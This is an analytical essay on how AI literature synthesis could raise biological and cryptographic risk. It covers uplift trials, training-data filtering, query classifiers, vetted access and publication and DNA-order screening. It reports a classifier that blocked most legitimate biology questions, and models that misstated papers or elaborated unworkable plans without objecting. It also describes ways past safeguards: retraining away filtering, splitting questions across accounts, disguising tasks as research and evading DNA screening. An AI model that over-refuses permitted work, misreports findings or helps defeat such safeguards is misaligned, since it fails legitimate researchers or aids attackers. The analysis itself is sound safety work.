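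HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice, a way of moving the grid that leaves it looking the same. They had not settled whether an attacker could find such a symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how several copies of Claude Mythos Preview reviewed the literature, worked on the mathematics and ran computational experiments. One copy rejected the key idea too early, but another found how to make it work.

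The whole process took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on organising the project.

The attack reduced the expected work of breaking HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack should take about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. If each step took equally long, the old attack would need about 28,000 years on the same machine. Larger versions of HAWK are still impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as intended, and HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency. PostQuantum.com reports that the designers withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published the attack.

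The attack began as literature synthesis, since the model had to find what earlier researchers had proved and which question they had left open. It used well-known mathematical tools but depended on original computation, so it was also primary research. It left none of the traces in the table, because there were no materials to order and no laboratory staff to become suspicious.

Checking the result was also easy, because anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered the secret key. Not all computer work can be checked this way. In the same project, Mythos Preview sped up an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, by a factor of 200 to 800, but the attack is still far too slow for anyone to run. The model took a week to devise it, and two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was correct.

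Being able to check a result quickly helps attackers as much as defenders. Someone who finds a practical attack on a signature scheme that is in use can test it privately and then use the same code to do harm.

HAWK was a favourable case for defenders because nobody had deployed it, its designers had published it so that others could look for flaws, and Anthropic told them about the attack in June, before making the attack public. Replacing a scheme that already protects banks and websites would take much longer. HAWK was also favourable for the model, which had a precise target and could check whether it had succeeded. The successful search cost $100,000, and someone trying other schemes might pay for several searches that find nothing. That is a lot of money for one person but little for a government or a successful criminal group.

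Anthropic could see the whole attack develop because it was running the model. An outside attacker who used a company's model for 60 hours would also leave a long record with that company, which might give it a better chance of noticing the attack than a single conversation would. But a group that ran a capable open model on its own machines would leave no record with any company.

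## How much does such synthesis help people in tests?

An uplift study measures how much better people do a task with a language model than without one. Researchers split the participants into two groups, ideally at random, and give the model to only one of them. Markers then score everyone's work without knowing who had the model.

The result depends heavily on what the control group is allowed to use. Satellite navigation would seem more helpful in a test where the control drivers had no map than in one where they did. For dangerous tasks, the control is usually a person with an internet connection, since any would-be attacker already has one. Anthropic says it measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, when models were much weaker. That baseline is reasonable for measuring how much AI has changed the danger overall, but it can't show how much a new model adds to last year's.

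Much of the published evidence has no control group. Either experts try a model and say how much it helped, or researchers test the model by itself with an exam. Both methods are cheaper than a trial, but they give only indirect evidence of how much a model improves people's performance.

### The early studies found little

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) ran the best-known early study for RAND, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. They compared attack plans written by 36 people, ranging from novices to experts. Some participants had a language model as well as the internet, while the control group had only the internet. People with one of the two models scored slightly lower than the control group and people with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The participants used public versions of the models, which often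 refused to help, so the results partly reflect those refusals.

OpenAI avoided that problem in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) by giving participants a research version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. It tested 50 experts with PhDs and 50 students. With the model, the experts' answers scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and the students' answers scored 0.25 points higher. These gains were also not statistically significant, but if they were real, the model helped the experts more than the students.

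Most trials only test whether a model can help someone plan or carry out a task. In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, Esvelt (2025) tested something closer to literature synthesis by asking biologists with graduate training to predict the consequences of a kind of organism they had not studied. Those with a model did slightly worse than those without one, though the difference could easily be due to chance, and some of them had believed false statements in its output.

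All of these results come from models that are now out of date, but they are still a useful warning that small studies can miss a real effect. If four of five people using a model succeed and only one of five in a control group does, the difference is not statistically significant.

### What experts say about newer models

In April 2026, Anthropic recruited more than a dozen experts in fields such as virology, immunology and biosecurity to test Claude Mythos Preview. They worked on catastrophic scenarios using a version of the model with its safeguards removed, then rated its help from 0 to 4. A 0 meant the model added nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches. A 1 meant it gave a rudimentary synthesis of published work that a junior specialist could produce, and a 2 meant it gave specific information that saved an expert meaningful time. A 3 meant its help was comparable to consulting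 a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 meant it offered insights that few experts in the world could provide.

The median rating was 2. Two of the biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4. A harmful equivalent of Swanson's fish oil idea would presumably have earned a 4, so these ratings suggest that none of the experts got one. That is mildly reassuring, but a dozen or so people could easily fail to find something rare.

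The experts' comments were consistent with the findings from beneficial research. They said the model could compress weeks of reading across several disciplines into a single session but was weak on problems that needed a new approach. It tended to propose complicated plans over simple ones, and it stated speculation as confidently as established fact. One expert said some of its technical suggestions would have guaranteed failure.

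Ratings have not changed much with later models. Anthropic did say in June that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But when Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 in September, the biology experts' median rating was again 2, and those who had tried both models rated the new one as equal to Mythos 5 or worse. Of three chemistry experts, two found Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it a 0. Ratings that far apart may reflect the experts and how they used the model as much as the model itself. Anthropic found Claude Opus 5.5, released later that month, only modestly different.

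Reviewers described Mythos 5.1 as a very reliable partner for reviewing and synthesising literature. It almost never invented a citation, a large improvement on GPT-4o's record in the OpenScholar tests. But Anthropic reports that it occasionally misrepresented what a real paper had found. These errors are harder to catch than invented citations, which anyone can check, because noticing a slight misstatement requires reading the paper and understanding the field.

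SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, examined two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The later version outscored essentially every human expert on four sets of biology questions. It scored 52% on a test of practical virology, where experts with internet access had averaged about 22% on questions in their own areas.

Three biologists from SecureBio also spent about 22 hours questioning the two versions. In one conversation, a biologist described a set of samples and a research aim, and the model proposed experiments that largely matched those in an unpublished follow-up study. This is a small backtest, and like the one at Imperial, it started from a question that experts had already chosen. SecureBio thought the model's tendency to stay at a conceptual level would make it less useful to novices, but that high-level direction might still help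 experienced people. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio reported "meaningful expert uplift" from the next model, but noted that it still needed a person's judgement.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places that model in the company's High category for biology. The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins with computer security, where Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level. It then covers topics such as jailbreaks, alignment and monitoring, but does not mention biological uplift.

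### Plans and protocols on paper

In Anthropic's most informative controlled trial of Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons or defence each had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult but published piece of virology. Markers checked 18 critical points, where any mistake would make the whole procedure fail. The table gives Anthropic's reported results for three models.

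| Who wrote the protocols | Protocols | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Six other biologists had only the internet and did significantly worse than those with Mythos Preview. They earned roughly a third of the available marks, while those with the model earned a little under two-thirds. The model therefore gave real help to people who already had doctorates.

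The differences between models are less certain. Opus 4.6 is newer than Opus 4.5, yet its users made more critical mistakes. The Opus 4.5 group might have benefited from being able to spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. But with only ten people in each group, the gap may be noise, and so may some of the improvement with Mythos Preview.

Nobody produced a protocol that would have worked. The best one written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, and all but two had at least four. With an average of 4.3 failures in 18 critical points, people got each point right about 76% of the time. As a rough estimate, if mistakes were independent, the chance of getting all 18 right would be less than 1%. Anthropic had said in advance that it would consider an average below 1.8 failures notable. An average of 1.8 would put the chance of getting all 18 right at about 15%.

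The strangest result is in the last row of the table, where the model did about as well alone as it did with a biologist in charge. The biologists may have been unable to tell which of its suggestions to overrule.

This trial measured how well a model coaches someone through a known method. Another came closer to testing new ideas. Ten biologists had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to devise a plan for a biological catastrophe, and outside experts graded the results. The graders found no plan that both relied heavily on the model's help and was likely to succeed. In some cases, a participant proposed something unworkable and the model elaborated it without objecting. Anthropic contrasts these participants with its expert red-teamers, who could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios, so the model's help did not make up for the expertise the participants lacked.

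Anthropic has since tried to measure the same ability through defensive work, which is safer to study and easier to discuss. In an exercise with Mythos 5.1, five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. The biologist was a plant disease specialist in two teams and a general microbiologist in the other three.

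The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans had come from specialists. The best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure and got the highest mark for innovation. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. Anthropic concludes that generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise in this exercise, though specialists still did slightly better because they noticed technical problems the model had missed.

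This is the best evidence so far that a model can substitute for knowledge of a particular field, and it points the opposite way from the trial with Mythos Preview. But every team used the model, so it is unclear how much the results of specialists and generalists would have differed without it. Five teams is also a very small sample. The graders only read the plans, so two plans that looked equally good might have performed very differently on real crops.

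The exercises had grown by November, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results of two of them, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare-earth metals. Each had 16 participants, and 13 in the virus exercise and 14 in the metals exercise said that the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

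No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, even after what sounds like a large jump in two months. Saving someone three weeks on a plan that won't work does not bring them three weeks closer to their goal. The model supported literature review very well, but it had the familiar faults of citing papers that were only superficially relevant and exaggerating how new its ideas were.

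### Novices, on screen and in the laboratory

The largest measured effects come from novices answering questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, the novices with models beat the experts.

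Novices using the models still did worse than the models did alone, perhaps because they asked the wrong question or replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

The effect is smaller in the laboratory. The largest trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 153 novices to do a series of practical tasks modelled on work in virology, with or without language models. Across the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success 1.42 times as likely, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have made people somewhat less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely. Novices with models did comparatively well at growing cells and tended to make more progress.

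*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), by Romero-Severson and colleagues, reports a trial with only ten participants, who tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a human protein. The results again favoured the group with models, but the difference was not statistically significant. In both trials, wrong answers from the models sometimes slowed people down, and the participants lacked the basic skills to make good use of the correct answers.

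Models may still have helped novices in the laboratory in these trials, since the interval reaches 2.62. But the trials make it unlikely that mid-2025 models gave novices anything like the fourfold advantage they had in on-screen tests. Models have improved a lot since then. More importantly for literature synthesis, there seems to be no published laboratory trial with experienced scientists, who are most able to act on a new idea.

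### How far can these tests be trusted?

Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed with Anthropic that it probably fell short of CB-2, the company's threshold for help with novel weapons. They were less satisfied with how Anthropic reached that judgement, which depended mostly on the opinions of a few experts, perhaps fewer than ten. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the same tests, calls the tests "largely vibe checks" and says this is because the models kept passing the formal ones.

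Anthropic does not really dispute this. In April, it acknowledged that its assessments increasingly relied on subjective judgement. In September, it added that automated tests were necessary but not sufficient, because they could miss the effect of a model that makes biological research more productive. That is a good reason to use experts, but it doesn't justify using so few. Mowshowitz also asks what result would have put a model over the threshold. He thinks the small improvement in Mythos 5.2 probably didn't matter, but doubts that this method would give advance warning of an improvement that did.

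Some features of the tests probably make models look weaker than they are. A real group could spend months learning to use a model, whereas most participants had 16 hours. In a task where models and people analysed unpublished biological data, the outside reviewers estimated that the people had received two to ten times as many resources as the models. When Anthropic tried this task with a much larger budget and reports from earlier attempts, Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. The version used for red-teaming, which had its safeguards removed, may also have had worse judgement than the released model, and it occasionally refused to help. Anthropic says this modestly reduces its confidence in the results.

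Other features of these tests make models look more useful than they would be in a real attempt. Participants receive a well-defined task and don't have to find materials, avoid attention or make anything work. Anthropic says that even a perfect score in the protocol trial would leave a significant gap between writing the protocol and carrying it out.

The research group Epoch AI already made this gap a central complaint in 2025, when its *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reviewed the tests behind Claude Opus 4 and its rivals. It concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop weapons, largely because they were often written exercises, which can't test hands-on skill, and barely covered access to laboratories and equipment. Epoch AI still thought Anthropic was right to take precautions, since the tests could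 not rule the danger out. It also warned that laboratory trials could overstate or understate the danger. A trial that supplies the equipment removes an obstacle a real group would face, while a short one gives people less time to learn from failure than a determined group would have.

The same analysis also criticizes secrecy. For one trial, Anthropic had said that it would worry about a fivefold improvement over a control group that scored 25%. Taken literally, that would be a score of 125%, and Anthropic had not said whether scores could exceed 100%. Four of the eight companies that Epoch AI looked at had apparently published nothing about biological tests. Companies have good reason to withhold the details of a dangerous task, but publishing the range of possible scores isn't dangerous. Anthropic's more recent documents are more open, giving the rating scales, the group sizes and the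 results that would have counted as notable.

A company that tests its own model also has an obvious conflict of interest, because a worrying result may oblige it to restrict a product. Anthropic did have external experts grade the plans made with Mythos Preview, a firm called Frontier Design Group helped run the crop exercise, and government organisations were among those that tested Mythos Preview for weapons risks. But Anthropic chose the tests and drew the conclusions. The outside reviewers noted that Anthropic had published no independent assessment of chemical and biological risks for Mythos 5.1, although it had published one for other risks. They suggested letting an outside organisation see the unpublished data and state its own conclusion, which would address the conflict of interest without making the dangerous details public.

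### Why models help most where users know least

Several experts who tested Mythos Preview independently told Anthropic that it was most helpful in the areas they knew least about. The simple explanation is that people have more to learn outside their own field. A virologist might save weeks by reading a summary of an unfamiliar branch of chemistry, but would gain little from one about virology.

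One of the experts gave a less flattering explanation: people may not notice a model's mistakes outside their own field. The answers about chemistry could be just as flawed as those about virology and still seem better to a virologist. The tests of Mythos 5.1 gave this some support. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them into their plans. The errors included quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that turned out to be guesses.

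Both explanations can be true, which may be why studies disagree about who benefits most. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, all of which must be right, and a model gets each step right 90% of the time. An expert working alone gets 95% of steps right and a novice gets 30%. When they use the model, the expert corrects 80% of its mistakes and the novice 10%. These figures are made up, and the calculation assumes mistakes are independent.

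| | Each step right, alone | Each step right, with the model | Whole plan right, alone | Whole plan right, with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 30% | 91% | Almost 0% | 15% |
| Expert | 95% | 98% | 36% | 67% |

A test that marks each step separately would show that the model helped the novice enormously and the expert hardly at all, while a test of the whole plan would show that it helped the expert about twice as much as the novice, in percentage points. Question sets are like the first test, and protocols with 18 critical points are like the second. So Zhang and colleagues' fourfold improvement doesn't mean that novices are now close to completing a long project, and an expert's small improvement on a quiz could matter a great deal in practice.

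Literature-based discovery makes checking even harder, because someone who joins findings from two fields is usually an outsider in at least one of them. Swanson had no medical training with which to judge whether the reports on blood viscosity were sound. A person with a harmful aim would be in the same position, and a model would help them most with the half of the argument they were least able to judge. They could recruit a specialist in the unfamiliar field, but then they would need the model less, and one more person would know about the plan.

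## What can be done about the risk, and at what cost to science?

Developers can keep dangerous material out of a model's training data or limit what users may ask. Funders and journals can limit what scientists study and publish. Most of these measures were designed to stop the spread of dangerous facts already written down. They tend to work less well against latent knowledge, which exists only in pieces.

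### Filtering the training data

Filtering training data is meant to keep a model from learning dangerous facts, so that it can't repeat them. Filtering matters most for open models, because anyone can download one and train it further. Developers had tried to protect such models with extra training at the end, but a few hundred steps of further training could usually undo that protection. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether protection from filtering lasts longer. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

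The filter had two stages. First, a simple program searched the training text for terms that a language model had taken from about 24,000 documents on sensitive biology. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, over 90% of the total, went straight into the training data. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, then selected which of the rest to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, which was 8–9% of the total.

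The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology. On questions about sensitive biology, the filtered models did no better than guessing when they couldn't compare the possible answers side by side. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on papers about the removed subject. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by the older methods. These results are impressive for such a cheap method, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, and a serious group could run a much longer one.

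Filtering also throws away useful science. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that when the classifier catches 98% of the sensitive documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are sensitive. EvolutionaryScale accepted a similar loss when it left millions of viral sequences out of the training data for ESM-3, a model of proteins. Nick Sofroniew of the company said that ESM-3 remained useful for most purposes but got worse at some tasks involving viruses, which made it less valuable to people developing vaccines (National Academies, *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research*, 2025, a workshop record).

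Shilov and colleagues propose training the model on everything, but confining what it learns from flagged documents to a small set of parameters that the developer later deletes. Sensitive text that wasn't flagged tends to affect the same parameters, so labelling mistakes do less harm. In a small model trained on Wikipedia, this method removed knowledge of biology with less damage to other subjects than filtering did, though the model learned those subjects about 6% more slowly.

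Removing words instead of whole documents also preserves more of the training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 learned some French from short quotations in English web pages, so a few sentences in an otherwise harmless document can matter. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because their models, with at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities. When they replaced medical tokens with a placeholder, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. Removing whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to training with one 30th of the computation. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because the models people worry about are far larger than these.

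Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained a model to be bad at medicine. They removed the documents with the most medical content from the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The table compares this method with others in models of about a billion parameters. The figures show the increase in loss over an unfiltered model, where loss measures how poorly a model predicts the right answer.

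| Method | Added loss on medical questions | Added loss on biology questions | Medical text needed to undo it (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Removing tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 |
| Removing documents, then unlearning after training | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 |
| Removing documents, with suppression during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 |

Suppression took about 20 times as much text to undo as filtering alone, and did only slightly more damage to the model's knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject the researchers wanted to keep. But undoing it took two million tokens, which is about 0.01% of the training data, or perhaps a few hundred full-length papers, and an attacker could easily collect that much.

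Filtering lasted for 300 million tokens in one study and 100,000 in the other, but the studies used different subjects and tests. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer specialised questions. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well it predicted medical text in general, and a model can get better at that partly by picking up the style. Neither figure shows how long a filter would last in a much larger model.

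### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose that in 1985 a developer had wanted to stop a model from concluding that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome. No filter could have found a paper stating the link, because none existed. Removing every paper on Raynaud's would have worked, since the model would have lacked half of the argument. But it would also have made the model useless to anyone treating the condition, and the developer would have had to know in advance that Raynaud's was the subject to remove.

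Filtering out a whole subject can prevent some literature synthesis, because one missing link breaks the chain of findings that leads to a conclusion. It works only if at least one link belongs to a subject that someone has thought to filter, so it would not stop a dangerous conclusion that joins two harmless-looking fields.

A model may also be able to work out a removed fact from the text that remains. Treutlein and colleagues showed that a model could identify cities that its training documents never named. Glarou and Jaggi warn that a model can still learn about a subject from the remaining text, however carefully the developer selects it. But none of these filtering studies set out to test whether a model could recover a removed fact by combining others. The city experiment supplied thousands of clues about each city, so a fact with only a few clues would probably be much harder to recover,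 though newer models may need fewer.

The other limit is that a model that can search may read what its developer removed from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert would find hard to answer unaided but trivial with the right abstract. The filtered models did well once they had the abstract. A method called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text, stopped them from using it. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the abstract.

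O'Brien and colleagues add that a model with a search tool probably gives little extra help in such cases, because a person could use the same tool directly. That is reasonable for a fact already in print, but not for latent knowledge, which a search alone wouldn't find.

In the test, each abstract contained the answer. A more direct test of synthesis would give a filtered model two abstracts that together imply an answer neither contains. The model might do worse than an unfiltered one, because it is hard to judge which findings to trust without knowledge of the field. Researchers could test this safely using medicine as the subject, as they already have for other questions about filtering.

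### Screening what people ask

A company that runs its own model can check requests as they arrive. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how it does this for Claude Fable 5. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, look for restricted biology in what the user asks and in what the model writes. If a classifier finds any, the request goes to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology.

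Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a weaker model instead. It expected this to frustrate people with legitimate questions, but the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months while it refined the classifier that does the blocking. In August 2026, after rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it, Anthropic reported that about 85% fewer biology requests were going to the weaker model. This means it now considers most of the requests it had been blocking acceptable. Users can now get help with things like lab results, symptoms and coursework.

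Buntz (2026) points out in *Anthropic doubles a science benchmark score with Fable 5.1* that Anthropic gave only a relative figure, an 85% cut in the harmless questions its classifier wrongly blocks. If the original classifier blocked 40% of harmless questions, the new one would block 6%, and if the original blocked 10%, the new one would block 1.5%. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but didn't report how many it misses.

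Professional research is still restricted. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design go to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company uses captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, to show why dangerous requests are hard to separate from legitimate ones. Scientists developed the drug by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash, so someone doing the same work today would be asking about toxins.

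Much of the burden therefore falls on the people who could make the best use of synthesis. Sending blocked requests to Opus 5, a weaker model, also makes good synthesis less likely without ruling it out, because Opus 5 can read papers and connect them too. In Anthropic's blind comparison, hypotheses from earlier Opus models beat those from Mythos 5 about one time in five.

### Letting some people through

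Anthropic offers vetted professionals a less restricted version of its model. *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with two levels of safeguards. Life scientists can get Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version, through a verification programme that Anthropic developed with the US government. At its launch in September, only American organisations could use the model. Buntz adds that the programme was by invitation and that Anthropic had not published the criteria for joining. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a similar scheme for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

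Vetting institutions makes sense because they have safety committees and something to lose, but it would have excluded an outsider like Swanson. At the National Academies workshop, participants suggested consulting scientists with fewer resources when designing such schemes. Jamie Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, proposed several tiers, with low-risk tools open to everyone and stricter checks for riskier ones. She thought small laboratories and start-ups could not pay for this without government money.

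Vetting is also an imperfect safeguard against the risk from synthesis, because the people best able to act on a harmful new conclusion may well work at institutions that pass the checks. It does let the company know who they are and keep a record of what they ask. That should deter some people, though it relies on somebody recognising a dangerous line of questioning.

### Judging questions one at a time

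A dangerous project is hard to recognise because a person can divide it into questions that are each harmless. A burglar who needs three harmless facts about a family could ask three different people, none of whom would hear all three questions. Thousands of students may also ask about a finding for every person who wants to misuse it, so a classifier that blocked the question would almost always block a student.

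A company that provides a language model can learn much more from all of a user's questions together than from each one separately. Suppose that a harmful conclusion depends on five findings, and that one user in 100 asks about each. Only one user in ten billion would ask about all five if interest in each were independent, but it isn't, since a specialist might ask about all five in an ordinary week. To know which five findings to watch for, the company would also already have to know the harmful conclusion. Even then, it could miss the pattern if the user spread the questions over several accounts or models from different companies.

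A user who splits up the questions must already have done most of the synthesis to know which five to ask. Someone who wants the model to find the connection has to give it the pieces together, and the conclusion may then appear in its answer, where a classifier can check it. So screening may work better against people who need the model to discover something than against people who only want it to fill in details. Screening will still fail if the answer looks like ordinary medicine, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors know how to disguise dangerous tasks as normal research.

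Watching for patterns also conflicts with privacy. A company that deletes every conversation immediately can't compare today's question with last week's. Anthropic is introducing a system in which business customers store their own data while automated checks look for misuse. By default, the customer carries out any human review. This protects a drug company's secrets, but it is a weak check on misuse by the customer's own management.

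None of these controls apply to an open model running on someone's own computer. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that open models tended to be six to twelve months behind closed ones. If that is still roughly true, restricting access to the best models mainly delays the spread of their abilities. The delay is worth having if defenders use it, for example if vaccine researchers get the stronger model first.

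### Screening what scientists publish

Restricting publication would affect every model that uses the literature. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) investigated how much sensitive material already appears on bioRxiv, a website where biologists post papers before peer review. They searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 papers from 2024 and 2025 for a list of sensitive terms and found 2,361 matches. They then had GPT-4.1 score the 1,000 most recent matches from 0 to 5 on 17 indicators of dual-use concern, and flagged any paper that averaged at least 3 on any indicator.

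The researchers flagged 232 papers, or 23% of those the model scored. All the scored papers had already matched the list of sensitive terms. If the same share of the other matching papers qualified, the total would be about 1% of everything they searched.

Even that figure is uncertain. A second model gave the same set of papers an average score of 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1, so the number of worrying papers depends heavily on which model scores them. GPT-4.1 was also fairly inconsistent when it scored the same paper again. It did not reach the usual standard for reliable conclusions on any of the 17 indicators, although it met a lower standard for exploratory work on eight. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they did no large-scale check against human judgement and did not read the full papers. They also stress that a flag does not mean that a paper is dangerous or that its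 authors were careless. Their results show that software can find papers worth a second look, but provide little evidence of how much harm those papers could do.

One suggestion is that journals keep abstracts open but restrict detailed methods to verified researchers, as some genetic databases already do. This could make it harder to copy a dangerous experiment. It would do much less to prevent someone from combining findings from different papers, which often requires only the main finding of each. Swanson, for example, worked largely from titles and abstracts, which would stay open.

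Reviewers also disagree about what is too dangerous to publish. At the National Academies workshop, James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which makes DNA to order, described the review of a report his company wrote with Microsoft about weaknesses in DNA order screening. Reviewers' opinions varied widely with their tolerance for risk. The most cautious tended to have the most influence, because the usual way to settle a disagreement was to remove information until nobody objected. Diggans wanted clearer norms for deciding what counts as a significant information hazard. RAND's *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025) notes that institutions lack clear guidance on these decisions and tries to provide some.

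### One project at a time

American policy concentrates on experiments. In July 2026, the government banned federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, if the consequences for society could be serious (United States Government, 2026). An independent body reviews projects that might have such results. Researchers who fail to recognise and report a banned result can lose their federal funding for up to five years. The policy asks journals only to consider stricter review of sensitive papers. It replaced a 2024 policy on dual-use research, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) from ASPR, the government office for health emergencies.

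Purely computational research remains permitted unless it involves a foreign country or organisation on a list of concern. A scientist could therefore use a language model to combine published findings without breaking the rules, and the ban would apply only when someone proposed to use the result to make or modify an organism. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government will instead set up a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

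Drawing the line at physical work is reasonable because most of the danger becomes real there. But reviewing each project separately can't reveal what several projects imply together. In the museum example, neither a reviewer of the paint historian's article nor a reviewer of the chemist's would have had reason to think about the seascape. The policy tells researchers to consider "informational" risks, but each assessment still concerns one proposal.

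To check a new paper for dangerous combinations, a reviewer would have to pair it with each of the 39 million abstracts in PubMed. At one cent per pair, this would cost about $390,000 per paper, and most of the alarms would probably be false. The other half of a dangerous pair might also not appear for another ten years. American officials can classify combinations of the government's own information, but they can't do this for the world's scientific literature. If a check did work, its list of dangerous combinations would itself be an information hazard.

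### The case for openness

Even restrictions aimed at physical experiments can hold back useful research. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the new American policy for high-risk pathogen research, reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 would stay on hold. About half of them study tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The article quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules but worries that this policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks it is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology expects the policy to weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks.

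Restricting access to the literature to stop models from combining findings would harm science far more, because nobody knows which papers could be combined dangerously. A censor would have to restrict large numbers of harmless findings, including those that lead to treatments. Rich governments would probably still get access to them, while small laboratories and independent researchers would not. Fewer people would also be able to spot errors in published results, which matters a great deal when models base new conclusions on old results.

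Anthony Gitter, a computational biologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued at the National Academies workshop that science should be open by default, with controlled access only for very specific needs. He also thought that researchers should consider risks long before publication, and that some work may be too dangerous to do. That seems a sensible approach to the risk of models combining published findings. A finding that is dangerous by itself can justify a restriction, but almost any finding in biology might be dangerous in combination with another.

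### Checking what people order

Someone who wants to act on a biological conclusion usually has to obtain materials, and a supplier can check the order without knowing which papers or model the idea came from. Many DNA manufacturers already screen their customers and the sequences they order, mostly under voluntary guidance. Nextgov reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were among the signers of a June 2026 open letter asking lawmakers to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. A new American screening policy covers only federally funded science, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should extend it to everyone else.

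Screening can miss new dangerous sequences because it works largely by comparing an order with sequences already known to be dangerous. Diggans reported that, in the pilot project with Microsoft, AI tools could alter proteins enough to get past some screening systems, which the companies then worked to improve. Screening also offers no protection in fields such as cryptography, where there is nothing to order. But it leaves scientists free to read, ask and publish, so it hinders their work much less than the other measures.
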